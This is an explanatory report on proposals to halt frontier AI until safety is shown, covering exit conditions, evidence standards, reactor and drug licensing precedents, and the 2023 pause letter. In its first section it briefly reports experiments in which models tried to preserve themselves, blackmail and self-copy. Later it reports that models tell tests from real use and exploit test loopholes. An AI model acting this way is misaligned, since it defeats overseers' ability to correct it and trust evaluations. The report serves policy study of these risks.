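# Treaties and Pauses That Make Frontier AI Wait for Proof of Safety

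## What a conditional halt is and how its terms are compared

A conditional halt is a restriction on the development of artificial intelligence (AI) that stays in force until a stated condition, called its exit condition, is met. Most often, the condition is that developers have shown their systems to be safe. The restriction can be a pause, a ban or a licence requirement, and it can bind one company, one country or most of the world. Since 2023, campaigners, researchers, companies and governments have proposed many such restrictions for the most capable AI.

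The case for attaching a condition rests on a problem that *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, calls the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities grow quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Governments that act early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. A conditional halt favours caution by stopping the work while the doubt lasts, which means forgoing whatever good the unbuilt systems would have done. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) gives that loss as the reason most proposals to limit AI envisage an end to the limits.

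### The technology and the feared outcome

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building their successors. General-purpose models can write, program and answer scientific questions, whereas a narrow system does a single job such as playing chess. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the leading general-purpose models. Because these models keep improving, a rule that applies to "frontier AI" without a fixed measure covers different systems every year.

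Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Some proposals would restrict only superintelligence, which does not yet exist, and leave present systems alone. But it is hard to know where development should stop. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft agreement with commentary, argues that limits must be set well below the level considered dangerous, because nobody can reliably predict when a system will develop dangerous capabilities.

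Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A large training run takes on the order of 10^26 FLOP, or a hundred million billion billion operations. Legislators and treaty drafters like this measure because a developer can estimate it before the run begins, when there is no model to test. But it is only a proxy for danger, because better algorithms and data also make models more capable. Finke therefore assumes that a cap on training compute would not by itself stop progress.

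Loss of control is a situation in which humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Researchers disagree about how likely this is. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, report that models in controlled experiments have tried to preserve themselves, use blackmail and copy themselves to other machines. These experiments show that the behaviour can occur under particular circumstances, but not whether it would succeed outside the laboratory. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), an October review, rates the scenarios as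 only weakly plausible but treats that finding as a reason to keep monitoring.

### Pauses, moratoria, prohibitions, licences and treaties

The terms "pause", "moratorium" and "prohibition" differ in whether the activity is expected to resume, though campaigners often use them loosely. A pause is a temporary stop. The campaign group PauseAI (2024), for instance, wants a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. A moratorium is much the same, but in law and diplomacy the term refers to an authority's formal suspension of an activity. A prohibition makes the activity unlawful with no presumption that it will resume, although its text may include a condition for lifting it.

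Under a licensing system, the law bars everyone from an activity and then admits applicants one at a time, as each meets the requirements. A licence therefore ends the halt for only one developer, perhaps for only one model, whereas the end of a pause lets all developers resume at once.

A treaty is an agreement between states, and it can contain different kinds of restriction. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is a draft treaty that would impose a moratorium on dangerous AI development. States could also use a treaty to agree on a prohibition or on common licensing rules. A single country can impose any of these restrictions by its own law, but developers abroad could then continue, which is why PauseAI asks for a global pause while urging individual countries to begin at once.

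A pause of fixed length is a borderline case because it ends on a set date, whether or not anyone has learned anything. Finke grades possible exit conditions on criteria including verifiability (whether everyone can tell if the condition holds) and accuracy (whether it tracks the real risk). A fixed time limit scores high on verifiability and low on accuracy. Developers who expect the pause to expire can spend it preparing a larger effort.

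### Five questions to ask of any proposal

Proposals that sound alike can demand very different things. Five questions bring the differences out:

1. What does the measure restrict?
2. Who bears the burden of proof?
3. What standard of evidence applies?
4. Who judges the evidence?
5. What happens if the evidence never comes?

A restriction may apply to training above a set amount of compute, a capability such as self-replication, or the release of a finished model. Compute is easy to count but only loosely tied to danger. Capabilities are more closely tied to it, but Finke notes that nobody has a definition of capability levels that would hold up against developers trying to get around it. A rule on release alone would leave a company free to train a dangerous model and use it internally.

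The burden of proof is the duty to produce the evidence, and it matters most when neither side can produce it. Suppose experts study a new model for a year and cannot tell whether it is dangerous. The model stays off if the developer has to show that it is safe, but goes ahead if a regulator has to show that it is dangerous.

On who should judge the evidence, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a common arrangement in safety-critical industries, in which the developer prepares the evidence, someone else reviews it, and a board or regulator decides. Sometimes the regulator both reviews and decides. Choosing a judge is harder for an international halt, because the states that sign may not want to be bound by a panel of experts. Finke points out that governments could be more or less cautious than such a panel, or could give more weight to unemployment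 and less to rogue AI. They might then see its verdicts as an intrusion on their sovereignty. The judge also has to withstand pressure from both sides. Companies with money at stake will work to satisfy the letter of a condition, and others may try to keep a halt in place after the reason for it has gone.

Existing treaties offer little guidance on what to do if the evidence never arrives. Finke looked at eight treaty regimes, covering nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, climate and the ozone layer, and found none that sets criteria for declaring its purpose achieved and ending the treaty. Their exit clauses mainly cover states that want to leave early. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the general rules, a treaty without a termination clause normally ends only when all the parties consent. One party cannot withdraw unless the parties intended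 to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. An AI treaty without a termination clause could therefore outlast the risk it addressed, or collapse when a major power no longer wanted it.

Finke's own recommendation would not make an indefinite halt the default. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Those who think the risk is extinction will find this too permissive, because failing to agree on what safety means does not show that AI is safe. Drafters of domestic rules may have given reopening no more thought. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to halt AI systems already in operation, argues that current provisions almost entirely neglect it.

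### Standards of evidence, from strictest to loosest

| Standard | What someone has to show | A plain example |
|---|---|---|
| Formal guarantee | A mathematical proof that the system meets a written specification, given a model of the world | A proof that a signalling program never gives green to two trains on crossing tracks |
| Numerical risk threshold | That the probability of a defined harm is below a stated maximum | Less than one chance in ten million a year of an event that kills 1,000 people |
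| Safety case | A structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use | A developer's report arguing that a chatbot is not capable enough to help anyone build a biological weapon |
| Specified tests | Satisfactory results on tests chosen in advance | Skilled testers try for a fixed number of hours to extract dangerous instructions, and fail |
| Scientific consensus | Broad agreement among experts that the work can proceed safely | A council of researchers advises that training may resume |

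The order roughly reflects how exact a claim each standard requires. Expert consensus is the loosest because it does not specify what evidence should persuade the experts, yet it could take decades to reach. The standards also overlap, since a safety case may use a numerical threshold as its objective and cite test results or a proof as evidence.

The table's risk threshold, a probability of 10^-7 per year, comes from a sample safety case by Buhl and colleagues and is too small to confirm by waiting for accidents. If accidents happen at a constant rate, an observer would need about thirty million accident-free years of operation, summed over all copies of the system, to be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below the threshold. So the estimate has to come from an argument about how the system works and fails. Engineers can make that argument for jet engines and nuclear reactors, but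 according to Casper and Mindermann, current methods do not support strong assurances of this kind about how frontier systems behave.

A safety case can rely on softer evidence because it must spell out its reasoning. Buhl and colleagues give it four parts: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. Because its scope is limited, a case for a chatbot with certain safeguards lapses if the company removes them or if further training makes the model markedly more capable.

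Tests are the easiest standard to apply, but also the easiest to overrate. Finke describes a trial in which testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful content. They succeeded many times, but no tester succeeded on all ten test cases. An open challenge then let more people try, and within five days several of them had defeated the system on all ten. Tests can therefore reveal a danger far more convincingly than they can rule one out. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

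When the condition is expert consensus, much depends on what the experts are asked. Finke considers asking a council for the probability of catastrophe over, say, 25 years, or asking whether researchers have solved a fixed list of technical problems, modelled on the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. The list would be easier to check, but its value would depend on the judgement of whoever drew it up.

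### What a formal guarantee consists of

In the strict sense, "provable safety" means a formal guarantee, which has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. The specification is a mathematical definition of which effects are acceptable. The verifier is a procedure that checks a proof that the system will satisfy the specification if the world behaves as the model describes.

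Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, set out a research programme on these lines for ARIA, a British government research agency, with electricity grids among the possible uses. For an AI system that balances a grid, the world model would cover power stations, lines, weather and demand. The specification might forbid blackouts above a certain size. The proof would then establish a statement of the form

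*for every starting condition c in the set I, P(unsafe outcome | c) ≤ p*

where I contains all the starting conditions considered plausible, possibly infinitely many, and p is the highest acceptable probability. A test samples a finite number of situations. The proof covers every situation in I, including those that nobody thought to try.

The weakness of such a proof is that it holds only if the world behaves as the model describes. Suppose the proof shows that the probability of harm is at most p when the model is right, and there is a probability q that the model leaves out something important. The real probability of harm can then be as high as roughly p + q. If p is one in ten million and q is one in a hundred, that limit is about one in a hundred, and a better proof would hardly lower it. The specification can also omit a harm that its drafters did not foresee. Dalrymple therefore wanted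 teams of humans to audit the mathematical models, which would have to be readable enough for them to do it properly.

*Algebraic World Model* (October 2026) describes software that explores an unfamiliar environment, works out its rules and writes them in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The software can then prove that certain outcomes are impossible, even for sequences of actions it has never tried. Lean checks only the reasoning from the learned rules, so further exploration has to test whether the rules are true. But because every assumption is written down, a wrong prediction can be traced to the assumption that caused it, which is seldom possible with a test score.

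Modelling a power grid is a far smaller task than modelling a society in which millions of people use a general-purpose AI for whatever they like. Dalrymple's programme aimed to demonstrate its method in at least one narrow domain, and he acknowledged that many researchers thought quantitative guarantees impossible or infeasible. Casper and Mindermann think it could be useful sooner to prove properties of the code that AI writes, or of the software that contains an AI system.

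Slogans that call for AI to be "proven safe" rarely mean any of this. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults by a non-profit that campaigns for limits on AI, reports that most do not support developing human-level AI until it is "proven safe and controllable". They also preferred oversight like that of pharmaceuticals, which regulators approve on evidence from trials rather than mathematical proof. A law requiring AI to be "proven safe" could set a standard that no frontier developer can now meet if the phrase were taken literally, or might accept good test results if it were read loosely.

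### Public consent

Some proposals also require public agreement. The 2025 statement hosted by the Future of Life Institute calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is both scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". These conditions are separate, because the number of people who favour or oppose building a system does not affect how safe it is.

Consent concerns how much risk is tolerable, and for whom. In *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, Habli (2025) defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk and argues that what counts as acceptable is a social question that the people affected, or their trusted representatives, should help decide. Experts might establish that a system carries a one-in-a-million yearly chance of disaster, but their expertise gives them no special authority to accept that chance on everyone else's behalf. Polls are a crude way to find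 out whether the public accepts it. In an analysis published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause "until safety is proven", which suggests a strong wish for caution but doesn't show what level of risk they would accept.

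## How reactor licensing and drug approval make the applicant show safety

People who want AI developers to demonstrate safety before they proceed usually cite one of two American precedents, the licensing of nuclear reactors and the approval of new drugs. Both are licensing systems in which each applicant must produce the evidence for its own plant or product. Neither requires proof of zero risk, and regulators have considerable room to decide how much risk is tolerable. The best-known nuclear benchmark, one damaged reactor core in 10,000 years of operation, is not a licensing condition.

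### Licensing a reactor

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies and created the licensing system that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now runs. Section 182 of the Act, codified in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, requires the applicant to supply whatever technical information the commission needs to find that the plant "will provide adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". Applicants make their statements under oath, and their technical specifications become part of the licence. Until the licence expires, the commission can demand more information to decide whether to modify or revoke it.

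Congress did not define adequate protection, and in 1990 the commission decided that it did not need a generic definition, according to an NRC policy paper (1999). According to a commissioner's summary of principles from the Act and the court cases, published by the American Nuclear Society (ANS), the NRC has wide discretion to judge case by case whether protection is adequate, and adequate protection does not mean "zero risk". The NRC considers cost only for improvements beyond adequate protection, which it can require if they would make the public substantially safer at a justifiable cost.

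A second phrase, "reasonable assurance", describes how confident the commission must be that a plant is safe. *Issuance of operating license*, a rule in the eCFR (the online edition of the federal regulations), requires reasonable assurance that the plant can run "without endangering the health and safety of the public". Neither "reasonable assurance" nor the first phrase, which describes how safe the plant must be, has a number attached.

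The commission can let construction begin before it is fully confident that a reactor will be safe. In *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians* (1961), labour unions objected to a construction permit for a reactor whose safety the government had not yet settled. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted the step-by-step approach. To issue the permit, the government needed only reasonable assurance that the company could build and safely run a reactor of that general type. Before the reactor could operate, the government would have to make a positive finding that safety was adequately protected. A company that builds while safety questions remain open bears the loss if they are not resolved in its favour.

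The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* sets out the two-step route by which most American reactors got their licences:

1. The company submits a Safety Analysis Report, which covers the design, the site, hypothetical accidents and the features that would prevent them or lessen their effects.
2. NRC staff check the application, hold a public meeting near the site and write their own Safety Evaluation Report.
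3. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent group of experts, reviews the application and reports to the five commissioners.
4. A board of one lawyer and two technical members holds a compulsory public hearing before the NRC issues a construction permit.
5. The company submits a final report on the plant's design and its operating and emergency procedures. The staff and the advisory committee review the safety case again, and people whom the licence might affect can request another hearing.

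Since 1989 a company has also been able to apply for a combined licence to build and operate a reactor. It must specify in its application which inspections, tests and analyses it will carry out and what results will count as acceptable. After construction, the NRC authorises operation only when it has verified those results. The final decision is more predictable because the company knows before it builds what it will have to show. This works only if everyone understands the design well enough to choose the right tests years ahead.

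### Fault trees and the 1986 safety goals

Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how likely an accident is. They start with events that could lead to trouble, such as a loss of outside power, and estimate how often each occurs. They then combine those frequencies with the probability that the safety systems fail. In a fault tree, they work backwards from a failure to the combinations of smaller faults that could cause it.

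Take a plant with two emergency diesel generators (the numbers are invented). It loses outside power once in 20 years on average, or 0.05 times a year. Each generator then fails to start with probability 0.02. There is also a probability of 0.001 that a shared cause, such as contaminated fuel, disables both. If the plant has no backup power, the operators fail to restore it before the core overheats one time in ten. The fault tree for the backup power gives

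*P(no backup power) ≈ (0.02 × 0.02) + 0.001 = 0.0014*

and the whole chain gives

*core damage frequency ≈ 0.05 × 0.0014 × 0.1 = 0.000007 per year*

or seven in a million. A full assessment adds up many such chains. In this one, the shared cause accounts for more than two-thirds of the risk, so an analyst who overlooked it would have put the frequency at only two in a million. At a meeting that the NRC documented, the risk analyst John Garrick suggested doing the sum with and without a given safety system to see how much it contributes. Without the generators, the result here would be about 700 times as high.

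The NRC adopted safety goals in 1986 in response to recommendations from the President's commission on the 1979 partial reactor meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Travers (2001), in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, told the commissioners that the policy "was not a regulation", though it had influenced later regulatory actions. AI proposals tend to borrow a subsidiary goal, a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. An NRC policy paper records an instruction to staff to use the goals generically and "not to make specific licensing decisions". An applicant whose reactor meets the benchmark must still satisfy the detailed regulations to get a licence.

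One in 10,000 sounds remote, but the United States has about 94 operating reactors. If each one sat exactly at the benchmark and they failed independently, the chance of at least one damaged core in a year would be

*1 − (1 − 0.0001)^94 ≈ 0.0094*

or roughly 0.9 per cent. That is about one event a century, and a chance of nearly one in three over 40 years. The calculation describes what the benchmark would allow, and real plants may do better or worse. Core damage also need not harm anyone outside the plant, because a containment building surrounds the reactor. Even so, the 0.002 per cent a year that a later proposal would set as a limit for AI is several hundred times lower.

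The reliability of the estimates depends on which accidents they include. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the NRC, called the industry's results too optimistic. It objected that they counted only damage to the core, although the used fuel in storage pools is also a serious hazard. It also complained that the NRC required plant owners to calculate accident probabilities without setting minimum standards for the calculations.

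### Approving a drug

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gained its power over new medicines in stages. *An FDA for AI* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) recounts that a 1906 law let the government inspect drugs and remove them from the market, but not block their release. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 added that power. Under this Act, according to a Supreme Court opinion on FindLaw, companies had to file an application for a new drug, and the FDA could stop the application from taking effect. If the agency did nothing, the application took effect. Amendments in 1962 ended that default and required evidence that the drug was both safe and effective.

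The current statute, in *Title 21* of the U.S. Code, bars anyone from putting a new drug into interstate commerce without an approval in force. Officials have 180 days to approve an application or offer the company a hearing, unless both sides agree to more time. They must refuse approval if tests show the drug is unsafe. The burden of proof is on the company because officials must also refuse if the tests "do not show that such drug is safe", or if there is "insufficient information to determine" whether it is.

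To show that a drug is effective, an applicant must provide "substantial evidence", which the statute defines as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. The evidence must allow such experts to "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug does what its label claims. Officials may accept a single trial if other evidence confirms its result. The FDA regulation *Adequate and well-controlled studies* elaborates on the definition and explains that controls are meant to separate the drug's effect from spontaneous changes in the disease, the placebo effect and biased observation.

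A company needs separate clearance to test a drug on people. It first reports the results of laboratory and animal tests to the FDA, and may begin a clinical trial 30 days later unless the FDA puts it on hold. In Phase I, researchers usually give the drug to healthy volunteers to look for basic toxicity. Phases II and III test safety and effectiveness in patients, with Phase III generally the largest. The company then submits its data to the FDA, which must explicitly approve the drug before the company can sell it.

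That decision weighs benefit against risk. Doctors and patients accept severe side effects from a cancer drug that they would not accept from a headache pill. The law requires officials to use a structured framework for such comparisons, though the framework does not change the criteria for approval. After approval, the FDA watches for reports of harm and can order further studies, often known as Phase IV trials. It must withdraw an approval, after offering a hearing, if new evidence means that the drug is no longer "shown to be safe". The health secretary can suspend an approval at once if there is an imminent hazard to the public.

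This later stage is weaker in practice than the rules suggest. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up studies and had submitted another eight for review. Once a product is on sale, the regulator loses much of its leverage because the company no longer needs the results to sell it.

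### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Both regimes have been under pressure to move faster. President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, on reform of the NRC, on 23 May 2025, according to a final rule that the NRC issued under it in October 2026. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that the rule lets companies use data from demonstration reactors run by the departments of Energy and War. An applicant must still show that its own plant complies and identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) describes a second October rule, which aims to finish most contested hearings in about a year, where they often used to take several. Hearings will now run alongside the staff's technical review, but neither rule changes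 what an applicant has to prove.

Larger changes are still at the proposal stage. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, describes a 553-page proposal as possibly the most consequential licensing overhaul in a generation. In September, gHale (2026) reported in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* that the commission wants to remove requirements it considers outdated and rely more on estimates of risk, for both existing and new plants. Part 53 of the regulations, a newer licensing route, keeps the phrase "reasonable assurance", and its text in the eCFR repeats the older finding on public safety.

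At the FDA, the changes are more in staffing and practice. The agency had more than 1,000 vacancies in November 2026, after a mass departure of staff the year before (Bilodeau 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). In December it was again under an acting commissioner, and some analysts expect no permanent head before Trump's term ends (Gardner 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*). The agency has also started a pilot programme that pairs drugmakers with research institutions to bring medicines into human testing sooner (Wu 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*).

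The amount of evidence behind each approval has also fallen. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, examined every novel drug the FDA approved from 2016 to 2024, along with 6,763 linked studies. From 2017 on, the most common number of studies supporting an approval was one. A count of studies does not measure their quality, and one large trial can be worth more than two small ones. But the statute contained the words "substantial evidence" throughout, so the trend suggests that writing them into an AI law would not settle how much evidence is required.

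### Unknown failures and open-ended uses

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, told a congressional hearing in 2023 that he wanted an "FDA-like regulatory regime for AI". Carpenter and Ezell examined what that would involve. They call the drug model "approval regulation" and define it by two powers that reinforce each other. The regulator can require tests, and it can veto the next step based on the results. Companies follow the regulator's testing standards because they need its permission. They also have reason to stay on good terms with it, because most of a drug company's profit comes from its newest products and the next one will also need approval.

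Such a regime depends on conditions that medicine largely meets, such as regulators knowing where to look for harm. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and after decades of measurement researchers can put probabilities on that danger. No comparable record exists for AI catastrophes, and Carpenter and Ezell consider this perhaps the greatest obstacle to an FDA for AI. Testers can only try the scenarios they think of. Banking supervisors ran stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, but did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A fault tree has the same limitation, because its total leaves out any failure that nobody has listed.

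People disagree about what should follow when risks are unmeasured. Under the drug statute, insufficient information is a ground for refusal, so a supporter of a halt can accept everything Carpenter and Ezell say about unmeasured risks and conclude that no frontier model should pass. Carpenter and Ezell reject that conclusion. They argue that being able to imagine the end of the world does not by itself justify the most restrictive response, and that a regulator should also consider how people would react as a danger developed. The essay *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* objects that a demand for models to be "proven safe" stops being comforting once one asks what "safe" means.

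In drug law, "safe" means safe under the conditions on the proposed label. For a blood pressure medicine, those conditions include the dose, the patients and the purpose. A general-purpose model has no such label, and the same system may help one person write a contract and another attack a computer network. AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation* therefore concludes that the FDA's approach carries over best to particular applications, and that applying it to the underlying models could be intractable.

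*Certified Safe* (2024), which favours approval regulation for frontier AI, notes that the FDA had authorised more than 800 medical devices that use AI. Those devices have defined medical uses, so their success is weak evidence that licensing would work for a model that can do almost anything. Even within medicine, *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* calls for special methods for evaluating large language models and for repeated performance checks at the sites that use them. Developers could make their systems more like drugs by limiting what the systems can do, which is the idea behind the "bounded AI" licences in the 2024 plan *A Narrow Path*.

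Drug trials also assume that the product stays the same. Researchers can pool thousands of results because every patient receives the same molecule. An AI model can change after approval, when its developer trains it further or another company connects it to new tools. Regulators would have to decide which changes create a new product. They might also need to approve how companies use the models they deploy. For this possibility, Carpenter and Ezell cite the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a discussion paper on what regulators of general-purpose models can learn from the FDA. But companies that deploy a model often know less about it than its developer does and have fewer resources to test it.

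AI is easier to test than a drug in one respect, because a developer can run the same model millions of times without endangering a patient. But more tests help little if they differ from real use, or if the model behaves better when it detects a test. Identical copies can also all fail for the same reason, like the two generators with contaminated fuel. And a good test score is only a stand-in for safety. Drug regulators accept stand-ins too, such as tumour growth in place of patient survival. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* reports that most adult cancer drug approvals of the past two decades relied on such measures. Researchers can later check how well a stand-in predicted survival, but nobody can make that comparison for a catastrophe that has never happened.

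### Danger before release

A failed drug is unlikely to hurt anyone while it sits on a shelf, but an unreleased AI model can do harm if someone steals it. If fears about loss of control are right, it might also do harm inside the company that built it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether developers should need approval for a large training run, for some later modifications, or even for operating a large data centre.

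Reactor licensing is the closer precedent for frontier AI, because a company needs permission to build as well as to operate. But the NRC has a detailed design to examine before construction starts, and engineers can calculate how a reactor of that design will respond to a broken pipe. Nobody can predict a new model's abilities that reliably, so a permit to train would have to rest on much weaker evidence than a permit to build a reactor. To get around this, a developer could divide training into stages and test the model after each, as drug companies do with their trials, so that permission for each new stage would depend on the results of the last.

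The regulator would also have to know that the work was going on. Drug developers register their trials, and doctors and insurers are unlikely to use a product that the FDA has never approved. For AI, Carpenter and Ezell see most promise in monitoring computing power, because large training runs need expensive chips and a lot of electricity, which regulators or data centre operators could track. Training methods that need less computing power would weaken this check. Developers could also move to countries with looser rules, and a dangerous model could affect people far from where it was built. Medicine offers some encouragement here, because European drug regulators were once less strict than the FDA but moved towards its standards, and many observers now consider them stricter.

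### Capture, delay and learning by experience

Regulatory capture occurs when an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. The danger grows when the industry holds most of the information, as in AI, where companies keep details of their models secret and often document their internal tests poorly. Independent oversight takes a large staff. Carpenter and Ezell count more than 60,000 bank examiners employed by American government agencies in 2022, and no comparable workforce oversees AI developers. The vacancies at the FDA show that even an established regulator can lose the people it relies on for its judgements.

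The opposite complaint is that approval takes too long. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the main cost of drug approval is the trials, so a faster official decision would save only part of it. For AI, *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that waiting also harms security, because people who defend computer networks need powerful new models early. It also argues that requiring approval for tools that generate speech could violate the American Constitution as a "prior restraint", a government bar on speech before it is published. The essay proposes voluntary testing, shared standards and a rapid response to specific threats instead. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* answers that companies have already broken voluntary commitments. That supports binding rules, but such rules could require tests and disclosure without giving the government a veto.

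Carpenter and Ezell defend the idea by citing the history of drug regulation, which took most of a century to develop. The FDA gained its veto before anyone had worked out modern clinical trials. Regulators could learn what to measure from lighter rules on AI, such as duties to register models and report incidents, before they gain the power to approve models. *Certified Safe* likewise lists preparations that should come before approval regulation for frontier models, and recommends that governments start the most urgent ones immediately.

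Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge a weakness in this gradual path. Drug law advanced partly because legislators could tighten the rules after crises. The worst outcomes people fear from AI might leave no such opportunity, so some advocates want strict approval from the start, before anyone has the experience to design it well.

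## The 2023 pause letter and the movement that followed

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, was the first widely read call for a halt to frontier AI. Published on 29 March, it asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two weeks before. The halt would last about six months, whereas reactor and drug regulators took decades to work out their standards. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the leading computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

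### What the letter asked for

The signatories wanted a pause of "at least 6 months" on training new models. Companies could go on selling and improving the ones they had. The pause had to be "public and verifiable" and include "all key actors". The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. As precedents, it cited human cloning and gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more dangerous.

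The letter used GPT-4 as its threshold without specifying a measure. OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute it used to train GPT-4, and "more powerful" could refer to compute, size, test scores or a particular skill. Two days later, in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), staff wrote that training compute was a good proxy for power and that a pause could apply above some amount of it, which they did not specify. They also described the pause as covering models "larger than GPT-4", which is a different threshold because a smaller model can be more capable.

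Two passages in the letter set different safety conditions. Under the first, developers should build powerful systems only once people are confident that the systems will do good and that the risks "will be manageable". People need sound reasons for this confidence, and the larger a system's possible effects, the more confident they have to be. The condition has no time limit, and it is demanding because it requires positive effects as well as the avoidance of disaster. But the letter does not specify whose confidence counts or what would justify it.

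The second passage describes the work to be done during the pause. Laboratories and independent experts would jointly write safety protocols, overseen by outside experts, so that any system that followed them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The phrase comes from criminal trials, where it describes how sure a jury must be before it convicts. A footnote cites as a precedent the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, under which AI systems should not "pose unreasonable safety risk". The OECD standard concerns how much danger is tolerable rather than how sure someone must be that a system is safe. If careful measurement showed that a model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster, there would be little doubt about the risk, but few people would call the model safe.

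The letter named no body to apply such phrases, as juries do in court and boards and commissioners do at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. On the day it appeared, Fortune (2023) described the overseers as "unnamed outside experts". The laboratories would have helped to write the rules for judging their own systems, and nobody had a method for showing that a system met the standard. It was also unclear whether the end of the pause depended on the protocols. The letter asked for a pause of "at least" six months, which allowed for a longer one, but it did not say what should happen if the protocols did not exist by then. Sympathisers who doubted that anyone could write them in time had to choose between reading "at least" as permission to keep waiting and refusing to sign a document that seemed to promise the impossible.

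### March to September 2023

The pause never happened. Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who leads the Future of Life Institute, admitted in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023) that he had never expected an immediate one. His main aim had been to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down. Musk had told a conference in June that he didn't think anyone would agree to the pause either, but wanted his view on the record (Fortune, 2023).

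Discussion of AI risk opened up after the letter. In May, according to Goudarzi (2023), the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind were among more than 350 people who signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement included no request to stop anything, which probably made it easier for them to sign. When the six months ended, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) listed congressional hearings, emergency meetings at the White House and a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law. It is hard to tell how much of this the letter caused, since ChatGPT's popularity was already drawing legislators' attention to AI. Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, complained that there had been plenty of photo opportunities but no new laws.

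By then the institute wanted governments to license the deployment of powerful systems instead, with each licence "contingent upon developers proving their systems are safe, secure, and ethical". The requirement had no expiry date, but it applied to deployment, whereas the letter had tried to stop training.

Tegmark wanted an "FDA for AI", under which companies that needed longer to demonstrate safety would have to wait longer. When Albergotti asked whether it would be too late by the time there was a system to test, Tegmark answered that governments regulate even the research on dangerous viruses. In remarks quoted by The Decoder, he also put standards before the pause, reversing the letter's order. He said agreement on safety standards would "naturally cause the pause", because companies could not go further until their models met them. The institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence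 went beyond both positions.

### Objections and replies

Some of the letter's first critics were researchers it had cited. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* described the concerns of four of them, including that the GPT-4 threshold was unclear and that the letter neglected harms AI was already causing. The institute replied that it also worried about discrimination, misinformation and lost jobs, and had supported laws to deal with them. It is consistent to care about both present and future harms, but the pause itself would have done little for people harmed by existing systems, since it left those systems on the market.

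Bernoff, a critic who went through the text line by line, called the letter "purely symbolic". He noted that its passive sentences described what should happen without naming who should do it. He thought an international agreement would take about a decade, and that governments would not give up their lead in the meantime. The institute replied that very few developers could train such models, and that they might welcome a joint pause because it would relieve the pressure to compete. It is easier to get a few companies to agree than most of the world's governments, but each company would still have gained by secretly continuing, and the letter did not provide for inspectors. Tegmark argued that China's government had been stricter with its technology companies than the American government had, and would not want one of them to build something that could overthrow it.

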